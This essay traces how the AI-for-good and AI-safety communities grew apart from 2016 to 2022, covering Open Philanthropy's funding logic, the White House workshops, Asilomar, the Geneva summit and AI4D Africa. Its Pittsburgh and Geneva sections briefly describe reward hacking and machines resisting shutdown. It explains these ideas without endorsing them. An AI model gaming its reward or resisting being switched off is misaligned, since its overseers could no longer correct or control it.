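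In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged AI risk as a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected its effects to be good on balance, and mentioned medical diagnosis, personalised education and sustainable energy. But his plan concentrated on risks because he thought they were the most neglected part of AI research. He gave priority to misuse and accidents over unemployment and inequality, which he thought would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

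Favoring neglected causes is a sensible rule for a single funder, but it counts against AI for good almost automatically. The more enthusiastic companies and governments are about AI in clinics and schools, the less neglected those projects look.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made its largest AI grant up to then, $5.5 million to launch a centre led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk by that autumn at about $7.5 million. By then Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, an AI company he was funding.

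### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy kept poverty as a cause when it took up AI. Karnofsky's reasoning starts from "worldviews", his term for sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the poor, and another might favour preventing catastrophes.

He compares malaria charities with campaigns for farm animals to show how far worldviews can diverge. GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity saved a year of human life for about $100. Corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar, or about one year of hen life for each cent. The campaigns are 10,000 times better value if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and they do no good if hens don't matter. The true value of a hen's year is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where both are equally good, so a funder could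 choose the likelier worldview and give it all the money.

Karnofsky objects that large sums run into diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the budget is ten equal shares. One share does *X* units of good under each of nine worldviews, and 5*X* under the best one. Then

$$\text{all on the best: } 2 \times 5X = 10X \qquad\qquad \text{one share each: } 5X + 9X = 14X$$

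Splitting the money evenly among the worldviews does 40% more good, even though the funder knows which worldview is best. It does even better if the estimates are unreliable. Suppose one worldview is really worth 1,000*X* and another is worth nothing, but the funder doesn't know which ones. An even split is certain to include the best worldview and gives at least 1,008*X*, while putting everything into the one that looks best gives about 208*X* on average.

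If the best worldview is *r* times as good as the others, concentration gives 2*r* and the spread gives *r* + 9, so concentration is better once *r* is more than nine. Someone who thinks preventing extinction is thousands of times better than anything else should therefore reject the policy, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He disagreed with that premise because he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in value.

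The calculation also doesn't show that an even split is best, and Karnofsky didn't claim that it was. If returns fall at the same rate at every scale, the best split gives the favourite about 53% of the money and yields about 15.7*X*. The figure of ten times the money for twice the good was also an intuition, and Karnofsky didn't apply it to giving cash to poor people, where he saw little sign of diminishing returns. His reasoning therefore limits how much a funder should spend on AI risk much more than on poverty.

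His second argument was about fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does should put some money into each person's most important cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose up to half of what the money could have done for their own cause, but everyone else would gain a great deal.

Practical arrangements did more than philosophy to keep the causes apart. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on each cause, with one to three colleagues giving informed feedback. Staff wanted each grant to be strong "by the standards of its cause/associated worldview". They compared grants with cash transfers where they could, and otherwise asked whether a grant would strengthen the community working on the problem.

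The same fortune paid for both malaria prevention and AI safety, with separate staff, goals and standards of proof. This separation spared the two causes a direct comparison, in which AI safety would probably have lost on evidence and poverty relief might have lost on expected value. But nobody's main job was to look for projects that belonged to both causes, although in 2026 the same funder issued a call on global health and transformative AI.

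### Who paid for data science for social good

AI for good got its money from governments, older foundations, technology fortunes and companies, and had no equivalent of Open Philanthropy. Most recipients called their work "data science" or "big data".

UN Global Pulse, which the United Nations started in 2009, took up the idea that Eagle and Horvitz had tried out on Rwandan phone records. Its *2014 Annual Report* (2014) covers projects using mobile-phone data, social media, internet searches and news. The Australian government supported UN Global Pulse's laboratory in Jakarta. The organisation also needed data as well as money, and phone companies and social networks owned most of the useful data. Its *GLOBAL PULSE Annual Report 2016* (2016) has a section on "data philanthropy", the term for companies sharing data for public purposes, and lists donors separately from partners. Both reports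 also cover privacy and public bodies' adoption of the tools. UN Global Pulse had to satisfy people on both points because it wanted phone records and government clients.

DataKind, which started in New York in 2011, relied on donated labour. Data scientists volunteered to help charities, sometimes for a weekend and sometimes for months. Its funders mostly paid for the organisation that matched them with projects:

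- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports science, gave $731,000 through the Fund for the City of New York, according to *How Sloan's Data Science Program is Trying to Make Sense of it All*.
- The Hewlett Foundation gave $100,000 for 12 months in July 2016. Hewlett Foundation's *DataKind Inc* (2016) specifies the product, a system to track volunteers and project opportunities and to share lessons learned.
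- Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, has supported DataKind since 2014. It later gave money to expand the service and to test predictive analytics on problems of financial transparency.
- Teradata, a data company, also supported DataKind. Its director of community relations told Sync Magazine's *Data for the Public Good* that charities were now asking her to introduce them.

These funders wanted charities to get help, and the charities got it. Some later won grants to hire their own data scientists, according to DataKind's founder, Jake Porway. But the work lacked continuity, as DataKind's more than 20,000 volunteers had worked on some 300 one-off projects, by the Rockefeller Foundation's count. Rockefeller and Mastercard's charitable centre later committed $20 million over five years. DataKind's *A Step Change* describes this as a move from separate projects to a few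 areas such as community health.

Two other programmes trained researchers. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and his wife Wendy funded the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, which began at the University of Chicago in 2013. Students spent a summer working in teams on problems brought by government agencies and non-profits. The US National Science Foundation supported computational sustainability, which applies computing to the environment and natural resources. In 2008 the foundation awarded $10 million to a group led by Carla Gomes at Cornell, as much as Musk's whole donation seven years later. The award was for basic computer science, so the group had to produce new methods as well as help conservationists. Dietterich, one of its leading researchers, also had a safety grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

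### What each kind of grant rewarded

The Hewlett grant gave DataKind a year to build a particular system, and Hewlett could check at the end whether it existed. The 2015 safety grants gave researchers up to three years to study questions that might turn out not to matter, and the funders mainly hoped that more good people would take up the subject. A data scientist who helped a charity through DataKind usually went back to an ordinary job afterwards, while an academic with a safety grant could hire a student and publish papers, and might then apply for another grant.

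Neither kind of grant required proof that anyone was better off. GiveWell demanded such proof from health charities, but its offshoot deliberately set that requirement aside for AI risk, and DataKind's funders never made it a condition of the grants described here.

Money doesn't explain how the separation began. By 2010 there had already been a symposium on AI for development and a sceptical panel on AI catastrophe, and most of the grants described here came later. Donors also didn't always keep people in one camp, as Dietterich's two grants show. Lack of contact can't explain the separation inside Open Philanthropy, where people who knew the evidence on poverty worked alongside, and sometimes lived with, people who worried about AI.

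The funders' criteria do more to explain why some projects were never proposed. If someone had sought money for a crop-disease app in 2016, GiveWell's health programme would have asked for trial evidence that a new app couldn't have. Open Philanthropy's AI staff would have considered the app useful but irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and in a field that companies were already entering. Hewlett or Omidyar might have liked it, but they had no particular reason to ask how more powerful AI might affect the country where it was used in twenty years.

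## 2016 and 2017: separate meetings on benefit and on safety

In 2016 the US government consulted researchers about the benefits and dangers of AI in separate workshops. In May, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops (Inside Privacy, 2016): law and governance (Seattle, 24 May), AI for social good (Washington, 7 June), safety and control (Pittsburgh, 28 June), and social and economic implications "in the Near-Term" (New York, 7 July). The office later added a fifth, at a summit for entrepreneurs in Palo Alto. More than 2,000 people attended in all, and officials drew on the discussions for the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published that October.

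### Social good in Washington

AAAI, the AI researchers' society, and the Computing Community Consortium co-hosted the Washington meeting. Both had played a part in the first meetings on AI for development. Wright (2016), in *The Future of AI*, lists the themes as urban computing, environmental sustainability, health and public welfare. Eric Horvitz, who had run the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future and the 2010 symposium, gave one keynote. Lynn Overmann of the White House gave the other, on criminal justice.

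Speakers described software that plans anti-poaching patrols, traffic control that cuts waiting times and emissions, and tools that predict complications from combat wounds. Apart from the wildlife projects, most of the examples that the National Science and Technology Council took from the day were American. The term "social good" now included city traffic as well as poverty in Africa.

The council's recommendations on public good were that organisations working on social justice and public policy should consider partnerships with AI researchers, and that federal agencies should release more open data for training AI. The council also noted that the agencies responsible for reducing poverty were badly placed to do this kind of work. The Department of Labor had $14 million a year for research, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health.

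This agenda assumed that the methods mostly worked and that the missing pieces were data and partners. It made AI for social good easy for researchers to join, as AI for development had been in 2010, but gave them little reason to ask how the methods might fail.

### Safety in Pittsburgh

On 27 June, twenty days after his keynote, Horvitz spoke in the opening session of Carnegie Mellon University's technical workshop on AI safety. Carnegie Mellon's *Workshop on Safety and Control for AI* (2016) also lists Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google and later a co-founder of Anthropic, on the programme. Tom Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who both held the institute's safety grants, spoke the next day at the public workshop that the university ran with the White House. So did Emma Brunskill, who had presented work at the 2010 symposium.

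Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that he and five colleagues had released that month. Several speakers referred to it, and the council's report quotes its list of problems in full. The running example is a robot that cleans houses:

- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nobody can write down everything it must leave alone.
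- Avoiding reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it could switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and its owners can't check every such decision.
- Safe exploration. The robot should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

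None of these five problems requires a superintelligent machine. In 2010, a researcher who took the catastrophe argument seriously had no obvious place to start, but now could start with any of the five. The problems were still relevant to the worry about catastrophe, because a machine that cheats on its reward becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

Officials came away with a more conventional idea of safety. The council reported that a common theme in Pittsburgh was the need to learn from the engineers who make aircraft and power plants safe, and it recommended building a "mature field of AI safety engineering". It thought fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprinted that judgement but still called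 the council's report very promising, because it also recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

The White House had also asked for public comments and received 161. In its response, AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it asked for government money for AI safety engineering. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics. Two, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also in Amodei's paper. The others were learning what people value without direct feedback, and "interruptibility", which means making sure that an algorithm has no incentive to resist being stopped. Sceptics and people worried about superintelligence had begun to agree on what to study, though for different reasons.

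### Inequality and work in New York

New York University's Information Law Institute hosted the New York workshop with two White House offices. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent a day discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare in closed sessions, then joined a free public event in the evening. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the meeting, and the speakers included Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist. Crawford and Whittaker later founded the AI Now Institute as a permanent university centre for AI ethics. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates its founding to November 2017.

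Fairness and accountability were common themes in Seattle, Washington and New York, but the council does not list them as a theme of the Pittsburgh workshop. It still put fairness and safety in the same chapter of its report, reasoning that both involve preventing unintended behaviour and showing that failures are unlikely. One of its examples was a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". To prevent such errors, the council recommended extensive testing, which Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon had argued for in Pittsburgh. Public-good applications, such as poverty maps and turtle tracking, had a separate chapter. The report therefore linked ethics and safety more closely to each other than to AI for good.

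### Asilomar and Geneva

The next two large meetings, one private and one international, differed more in subject than the workshops had. The Future of Life Institute held its second conference, after one in Puerto Rico, at Asilomar in January 2017. In June, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*; ITU, 2017, *AI for Good Global Summit Report*).

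| | Asilomar, 5-8 January 2017 | Geneva, 7-9 June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Future of Life Institute | ITU and XPRIZE, with 20 UN agencies |
| Sponsors | Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Alexander Tamas, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines | Kay Family Foundation, WikiOmni, Word4App and PwC |
| Guests | About 160 researchers, company leaders, economists and philosophers | More than 500 people from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and charities |
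| Main subjects | Jobs and prosperity; human-level AI; superintelligence; law, policy and ethics | Sixteen working groups, on subjects such as hunger, health, education, disaster relief, privacy and the future of work |
| Publicity | Recordings released only with the speaker's approval | Live webcast |
| Main output | 23 principles | A report with each group's recommendations |

No sponsor appears on both meetings' lists, but ten of the roughly 120 people whom ITU names as speakers in Geneva had been at Asilomar. They included Yoshua Bengio, Veloso, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Horvitz was on Asilomar's organising committee and spoke twice in Geneva by video link.

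The institutions overlapped much less. The Geneva meeting's list of participating organisations includes the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation, the US Agency for International Development and Canada's International Development Research Centre. It does not include OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy or the Future of Life Institute. At Asilomar, the only speaker from a UN body was Irakli Beridze, of the UN's crime and justice research institute.

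### Shared benefit in the Asilomar principles

The Asilomar principles came out of small-group discussions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the groups looked for principles that everyone could accept, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% of attendees supported. Researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk, helped with the drafting, and the centre reported over 1,500 signatures early on. Belfield counts several thousand AI researchers among the eventual signatories and says that over a dozen other sets of principles followed.

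Three of the 23 principles are about who should benefit from AI. Principle 14, "Shared Benefit", states that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", states that the wealth AI creates should be shared broadly. Principle 23, "Common Good", states that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, not one state or organisation. Several others are about the dangers. Principle 21, for example, states that planning against catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.

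None of the principles mentions poverty, disease or poor countries. They set conditions on how powerful AI should turn out, and a crop-disease project would satisfy principle 14 but get no help from it. The session on economics treated benefit similarly. Panellists discussed how automation could increase prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose, which is mainly a problem for countries that have already automated a good deal. One panellist, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, had advised the UN on the Millennium Development Goals, so the omission wasn't due to a lack of expertise on poverty.

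One person could easily work on both subjects without bringing them together, as Stefano Ermon of Stanford did. The council's chapter on public good cites his work on using satellite images to find poor areas. At Asilomar he spoke as a safety grant-holder in a session on verification and safe self-modification, and joined the panel on the technical agenda for safety.

### What Geneva said about safety

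*AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (TelecomTV, 2017) reproduces the press release for the Geneva summit. The release began with poverty, hunger, education, healthcare and the environment, then added that the event would "in parallel" explore the safe and ethical development of AI. The programme matched this description. Safety came up often, but none of the sixteen working groups was about it. The closest were the groups on privacy and security and on ethical development.

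Most of the dangers speakers raised already existed or were close. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned about weapons that select their own targets. Cindy Smith, who directed the UN's crime and justice institute, expected criminals to use whatever researchers built. Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization, asked whether a patient could sue a machine for malpractice. Much of the caution in Geneva came from the agencies that hoped to use AI, and Intellectual Property Watch's *Summit* contrasts AI enthusiasts with UN officials who thought the world should not yet entrust itself to robots.

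Russell's warning was closer to the one that safety researchers had been making. He compared people who give instructions to intelligent machines with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. According to De Geyter (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell also called it "ridiculous" to say that people can simply turn the machines off. Safety researchers expected a machine with a goal to resist being turned off.

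The next day, the rapporteur of the group on ethical development summarised a plan for controlling AI, in which people would monitor what a system does, assess how risky it is, and decide on a "kill switch". A year earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute had told the White House that keeping such a switch usable was an open research problem. An off switch is a good idea for most of the systems the Geneva groups had in mind, such as software that reads satellite images. But the difficulty does not appear in the group's published summary, although Russell had raised it in the main hall the day before.

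Speakers also disagreed about how far away advanced AI was. Bengio said that researchers were "very, very far" from human-level AI, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said that progress towards it had stalled. Russell disagreed with Marcus in the closing session, arguing that researchers already had many of the necessary parts. Most of the scientists who discussed superintelligence in Geneva were reassuring about it.

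Some of the Geneva discussions were about Amodei's problems under other names. Peter Lee of Microsoft pointed out that a face-recognition model suitable for Rio differs from one for Beijing or the United States, because existing models don't adapt well enough. This is distributional shift, which matters a great deal to anyone using a model trained in a rich country in a poor one. The group on measuring success discussed how the choice of targets changes people's incentives, which is how reward hacking begins. Better contact between the two communities could have helped the Geneva participants with these problems and given safety researchers more important examples than a cleaning robot.

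### Russell's advice to both sides

At the closing session on 9 June, Russell explained why he had spent so much of his plenary talk on risks. He said he had been sure that everyone else would talk about the opportunities, and that he had been right (transcript in ITU, *Closing Session*, 2017).

Most of his closing speech was about how to do useful work. AI researchers were eager to get hold of data and announce success, he said, but first they had to "listen to the people on the ground". He compared the researchers with doctors, who learned long ago that the patient matters more than the treatment. He had worked with the organisation in Vienna that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, using AI to look for secret explosions in seismic data. That problem was unusually well defined, and the organisation already had the data. Even so, he had to learn which data the treaty allowed him to use, and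 it took two years to negotiate a contract worth zero dollars.

Russell thought hunger would be harder to address. He doubted that AI was a large part of the solution, and thought researchers might have to go to places where people were hungry before they understood what it could do. He warned UN agencies not to expect deep learning to solve their problems by magic. He also said that many successful AI projects disappear because no organisation exists to keep them running, as development workers had learned from village telecentres. He hoped for good one-to-one teaching at low cost, which he thought could be possible in the medium term.

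Norvig gave similar advice. He described a project that sent nurses to African villages to look for treatable blindness. Some patients wouldn't walk several days to a hospital because they didn't believe anyone would operate on them, so the team gave them a certificate promising the operation. The hospital would have treated them without it, but the certificate worked because people trusted it.

Russell led an AI safety centre at Berkeley funded by Open Philanthropy, yet his advice here could have come from a development economist. So the people who worried about catastrophe were not, in general, uninterested in poverty or naive about it. Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke in the plenary on poverty reduction, where the programme listed him alongside the World Food Programme. He suggested that software that reads text aloud could make illiterate people partly literate.

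### Was the separation deliberate?

Nothing in these programmes or reports suggests that anyone wanted to keep benefit and safety apart. One White House office planned the workshops together and drew on them for a single report. ITU included Russell in a plenary on the "roadmap" for AI, and the session's description called for safe, responsible and ethical development. Russell's own account also makes an accident seem more likely than a plan. He said he talked about risks because the summit's name led him to expect that everyone else would talk about benefits.

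But some of the choices were deliberate. The New York workshop's title included the words "in the Near-Term", which ruled out speculation about superintelligence and separated AI ethics from long-term AI safety. The Future of Life Institute chose its guests and devoted two of Asilomar's four main sessions to human-level AI and superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, one of its sponsors, had already decided that risks were more neglected than benefits. Each organiser had a sensible reason for its subject, but nobody was responsible for the overall mix of subjects.

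These meetings also weaken the explanation that the two communities developed separately because their members never met. Horvitz, Russell, Norvig, Bengio and Veloso all took part in meetings on both subjects within a year. But they mostly spoke on the subject of the meeting they were attending, and when Russell didn't, the working groups carried on with their own subjects. Inviting the same people did little to connect the communities without a session, a budget or a member of staff for problems that belonged to both.

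Horvitz came closest to creating a shared forum for benefit and safety. In Geneva he urged people to invest "hearts and minds and dollars" in pursuing ambitious uses of AI and in addressing its dangers. He also described the Partnership on AI, which researchers at Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook had started in 2016, and which UNICEF, Human Rights Watch and XPRIZE were joining. The Partnership's board had chosen seven areas of work, including safety-critical AI, fairness, labour, and AI for social good. The Partnership covered all seven, but it was setting up working groups by topic and by industry, so safety and social good could easily end up in different groups again.

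Researchers from the safety side also took part in a conference in Japan that discussed how the world's poorest people could benefit from AI. The programme in the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* lists speakers from the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centres, and one discussion topic was "AI for the bottom billion". The participants endorsed a statement on cooperation and said they were committed to working towards AI for good.

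## 2018 to 2022: AI for good becomes a development programme

The 2017 Geneva summit ended with recommendations from sixteen working groups. Over the next five years, companies and aid agencies set up programmes with the grants and staff to act on such ideas.

### Google and Microsoft

In 2018 Google's philanthropic arm launched the AI Impact Challenge, which offered $25 million to organisations that wanted to use AI on social problems. About 2,600 organisations from 119 countries applied, and Google chose 20 in May 2019. The winners also got coaching and credit for Google's cloud computing service. One was Makerere University in Uganda, which wanted to track air pollution in Kampala with cheap sensors.

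Microsoft started AI for Earth, a programme for environmental projects, in 2017. By 2020 it had added programmes for accessibility, humanitarian action, cultural heritage and health. It grouped the five under the name AI for Good and promised $165 million for them, much of it as computing and technical help.

The same companies were also funding AI safety. Google owned DeepMind, which had a safety team, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. But the money for social good came from separate budgets and also served as publicity. The VentureBeat opinion piece *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) complained that Google, Microsoft and Facebook never explained what made their projects good, and seemed to think that working on energy, health or criminal justice was enough.

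### The Canadian white paper

The public programme began with *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018), which proposed a research agenda for Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), where Matthew Smith worked. Britain's aid ministry paid part of the cost.

The programme was meant to promote AI, but it began with a gloomy forecast. IDRC had funded work on digital technology for development for over twenty years, and Smith and Neupane expected AI to follow the pattern of computers, the internet and mobile phones, with real benefits that went mostly to people who were already well off. Poorer countries also had fewer people with AI skills, less tax revenue to cushion job losses, and weaker institutions to protect privacy. Smith and Neupane warned that if countries "continue blindly forward", they should expect more inequality, economic disruption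 and social unrest.

They discussed the risks of bias, unexplained decisions, surveillance, misinformation, job losses and cybercrime. They called most of these "short- to medium-term" risks, and left longer-term risks to an endnote. The endnote quotes the 2016 report of the hundred-year study that Eric Horvitz had set up at Stanford, which found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The endnote then adds that characters in a video game had learned to build super weapons and hunt the players, "which is slightly concerning!"

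Few safety researchers thought the threat was imminent in 2018, so the quotation isn't an argument against their view. Smith and Neupane had read some safety research. Their discussion of cyberattacks and automated deception drew on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI, which researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge and OpenAI had helped to write. They also cited an article by Nick Bostrom on openness in AI development. They used safety researchers' work on misuse but left out loss of control, and ignorance of the other community's writing explains little of that omission.

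The white paper's largest proposal was a global AI for Development fund. It would pay for centres of excellence in poorer countries to do research, work with the people affected and advise their own governments.

### Three African networks

African researchers had already begun organising. Data Science Africa first met in Nyeri, Kenya, in 2015. It runs summer schools and workshops, and it aimed to train Africans to work on local problems, from collecting the data to putting a tool into use. Its 2017 meeting was at the Nelson Mandela African Institution in Arusha, where Neema Mduma's team later developed its crop-disease apps.

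The Deep Learning Indaba (*indaba* is Zulu for a gathering) began in Johannesburg in 2017 as a week of teaching. Its organisers wanted Africans to shape and own AI rather than just watch it advance and receive the results. One of the founders, Shakir Mohamed, worked at DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had joined the 2015 discussion in Puerto Rico about an intelligence explosion.

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, started in 2019 to work on African languages, most of them low-resource. Volunteers, many with no formal training in the subject, gathered texts, trained translation models and judged the output. By 2020 they had published benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Masakhane demanded that people who speak a language do the research on it and get the credit.

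All three networks wanted more AI research and more Africans doing it. People who worried that AI was advancing too fast had little to offer them, but development agencies could pay for much of what the networks asked for.

In April 2019, researchers and funders met in Nairobi to plan an AI-for-development network in sub-Saharan Africa. The meeting produced AI4D's *A roadmap for artificial intelligence for development in Africa*. Naser Faruqui, IDRC's director of technology and innovation, told an interviewer there that IDRC helped scientists and innovators "solve their own problems that they define" (AI4D's *Naser Faruqui from IDRC discussing AI and its impact for development* (2019)).

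### What the first phase of AI4D paid for

IDRC and Sweden's development agency, Sida, launched AI4D Africa in December 2020 with CAD 20 million (about US$16 million), less than the budget of Google's single competition. IDRC first planned the programme for four years and later described it as lasting five. Unlike Google, AI4D Africa put much of its money into African institutions meant to outlast any one project.

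According to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, the programme issued nine open calls for proposals in its first year. The winners of its policy grants received between CAD 300,000 and CAD 1.2 million each:

- Research ICT Africa became the policy hub for southern Africa, and also ran an observatory on responsible AI for the continent.
- The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law, at Strathmore University in Kenya, became the hub for eastern Africa.
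- Niyel, in Senegal, built a network of French-speaking researchers and trained policymakers.
- The African Union's development agency worked on a model AI policy that governments could adapt.

The programme also set up three AI laboratories at public universities and supported nearly 100 local projects, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. In 2021 the Canadian and Swedish funders added CAD 8 million for eight pandemic projects, including a South African COVID-19 dashboard that over a million people viewed each day, by AI4D's count.

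These figures show that the money reached African institutions and that people used at least one of the tools, but not how many of the hundred projects worked or whether anyone's health or harvest improved. Like the 2015 AI safety grants, the programme was partly intended to build a research field, which takes longer to judge than an app.

### What "responsible" and "safe" meant

IDRC defines responsible AI as the practice of designing, developing and deploying systems that are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". It doesn't define "safe" separately, but the dangers it lists are inequality and bias, gender imbalances, threats to jobs, and oppressive government surveillance. In this sense, a safe system doesn't damage the rights or livelihoods of the people it affects. The policy hubs took up the same concerns. One early study at Strathmore found that women made up only 29% of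 Africa's AI workforce. The programme didn't work on AI safety as a subject in its own right until its second phase.

But the white paper raised some problems close to the technical ones that safety researchers studied. Smith and Neupane pointed out that developers often can't explain what a trained model does. They quoted the Stanford panel's worry that courts usually compensate people only for foreseeable injuries, while AI may behave in ways its designers didn't expect. They also recommended testing important systems for bias and errors before release and continuously afterwards, much as AI safety institutes would later test models for dangerous abilities.

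They also relayed the writer David Weinberger's suggestion that regulators should control what a system optimises. Regulators might, for example, require a self-driving car to prioritise reducing deaths, then injuries, then environmental impact, then journey time. Readers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would have thought of reward hacking, and known that choosing the right priorities is only part of the job. Regulators in Nairobi or Dakar would need to know this as much as regulators elsewhere, and IDRC could have paid someone to study it in their setting.

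### The Sustainable Development Goals as a measuring rod

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) were the obvious way for an aid programme to state its purpose, because UN members had already agreed on the 17 goals and their 169 more specific targets. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) examined whether published evidence showed that AI could help or hinder each target.

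The ten authors, whose fields ranged from engineering to social science, acted as the experts:

1. One or more of them took each goal and searched for evidence on its targets. They accepted published research, official reports and products already on sale, but not media stories or educated guesses.
2. A colleague who had not worked on that goal challenged the findings, and they discussed them until they agreed.
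3. A single published study was enough to record a link between AI and a target.
4. They then graded the evidence. A study with good data and general conclusions scored 1, a study with data but narrower conclusions 0.75, an anecdotal one 0.5, and a purely theoretical one 0.25. Each target took the score of its best study in each direction.

If one study with the second-highest grade found that AI helped a target, and two others, one with the top grade and one with the bottom grade, found that AI hindered it, the target would score 0.75 for help and 1 for hindrance.

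| Goals | Targets | AI may help | After grading | AI may hinder | After grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 77% | 31 (38%) | 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 55% | 20 (33%) | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 85% | 8 (30%) | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 71% | 59 (35%) | 23% |

The two lists add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both. The target on extreme poverty is one of them. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications that jobs require.

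The numbers are easy to overinterpret. They count targets, not people, so a laboratory prototype that might help with one target counts as much as a medicine that saves a million lives. Grading reduces the number of harms by about a third and the number of benefits by only a tenth, but this may reflect what researchers study more than what AI does. As Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge, scientists and companies have an interest in publishing positive results, and harms can take years to appear. Many of the helpful results came from laboratories or small datasets. The search also found only a handful of projects in countries without strong AI research, which are the countries where AI4D operates.

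Others repeated the headline figures without these caveats. In February 2023 the International Telecommunication Union was still using 134 and 59 to introduce an AI for Good event, according to IISD's *Event Highlights Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Enabling SDGs*.

The count did not include catastrophic risk, although Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was a co-author. In the discussion, the team called for "the AI safety research needed to keep these systems robust and beneficial" and for work on catastrophes that a fault in widely used AI could cause, giving finance as the example. They also mentioned that autonomous weapons could have catastrophic effects if they became uncontrolled.

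The choice of SDG targets as the measure explains more of the omission than the rules of evidence do, since a published theoretical paper could count, if only at a quarter weight. None of the 169 targets is about keeping advanced AI under control, and the goals run only to 2030. A disaster that killed most of humanity would defeat every target, but the method gave nobody a reason to look for a danger common to all of them. A programme that reported its results by SDG target would get no credit for reducing that danger.

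Goh and Vinuesa (*Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, 2021) later proposed an eighteenth Sustainable Development Goal on digital technologies, which might have covered AI safety. But they also wanted rules for particular applications rather than for AI in general, and safety researchers expected much of the danger to come from general-purpose systems.

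### Green's argument that nobody had defined "good"

The programmes' sharpest critics came from AI ethics. In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), Ben Green, a doctoral student at Harvard and a fellow of the AI Now Institute, criticised universities, companies and conferences for adopting the term "social good" without a working definition. Researchers relied instead on rough assumptions, such as that crime and poverty are bad.

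Green's evidence was that the label covered projects with opposite aims. Some tried to make police more accountable or find alternatives to prison, while others helped police predict and classify crimes. The Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society at the University of Southern California introduced one project by talking about groups such as ISIS, but the project's only publication was about deciding which crimes in Los Angeles were gang-related. It used data from the city's police, whose gang records Green considered notoriously biased. He argued that the project was a distinct harm to people who live with heavy gang policing. When critics raised the possible effects on minorities, a senior author replied, "It's basic research."

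Green also doubted that small improvements add up. At a 2019 workshop he compared the field to a "greedy algorithm", a program that always takes the step that looks best at the moment and can get stuck far from the best result (Green, in *"Good" isn't good enough*). A fairer tool for predicting who will reoffend might make sentencing slightly better but also make a bad system of punishment look scientific, and so harder to replace.

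Computer scientists at the same workshop answered that nobody can know what research will lead to or stop others from misusing it. That is true of some research, but it is a weak defence of a system for classifying gang crimes, because it is fairly clear who would use it. Others say that an imperfect improvement is better than none, and Green replies that one has to know what goal the improvement moves towards.

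Green's argument is strongest for policing, where people disagree about the aim itself. Few people dispute that a malaria test should find malaria, so the important questions there are whether it works and who gets it. The SDGs also partly answer him, since governments negotiated them in public. But they don't settle what to do when a project helps one target and hinders another, and Vinuesa and colleagues themselves call the goals a political compromise. Green wanted researchers to state their aims so that others could argue with them, not to adopt one official definition, and he praised Mechanism Design for Social Good for doing so.

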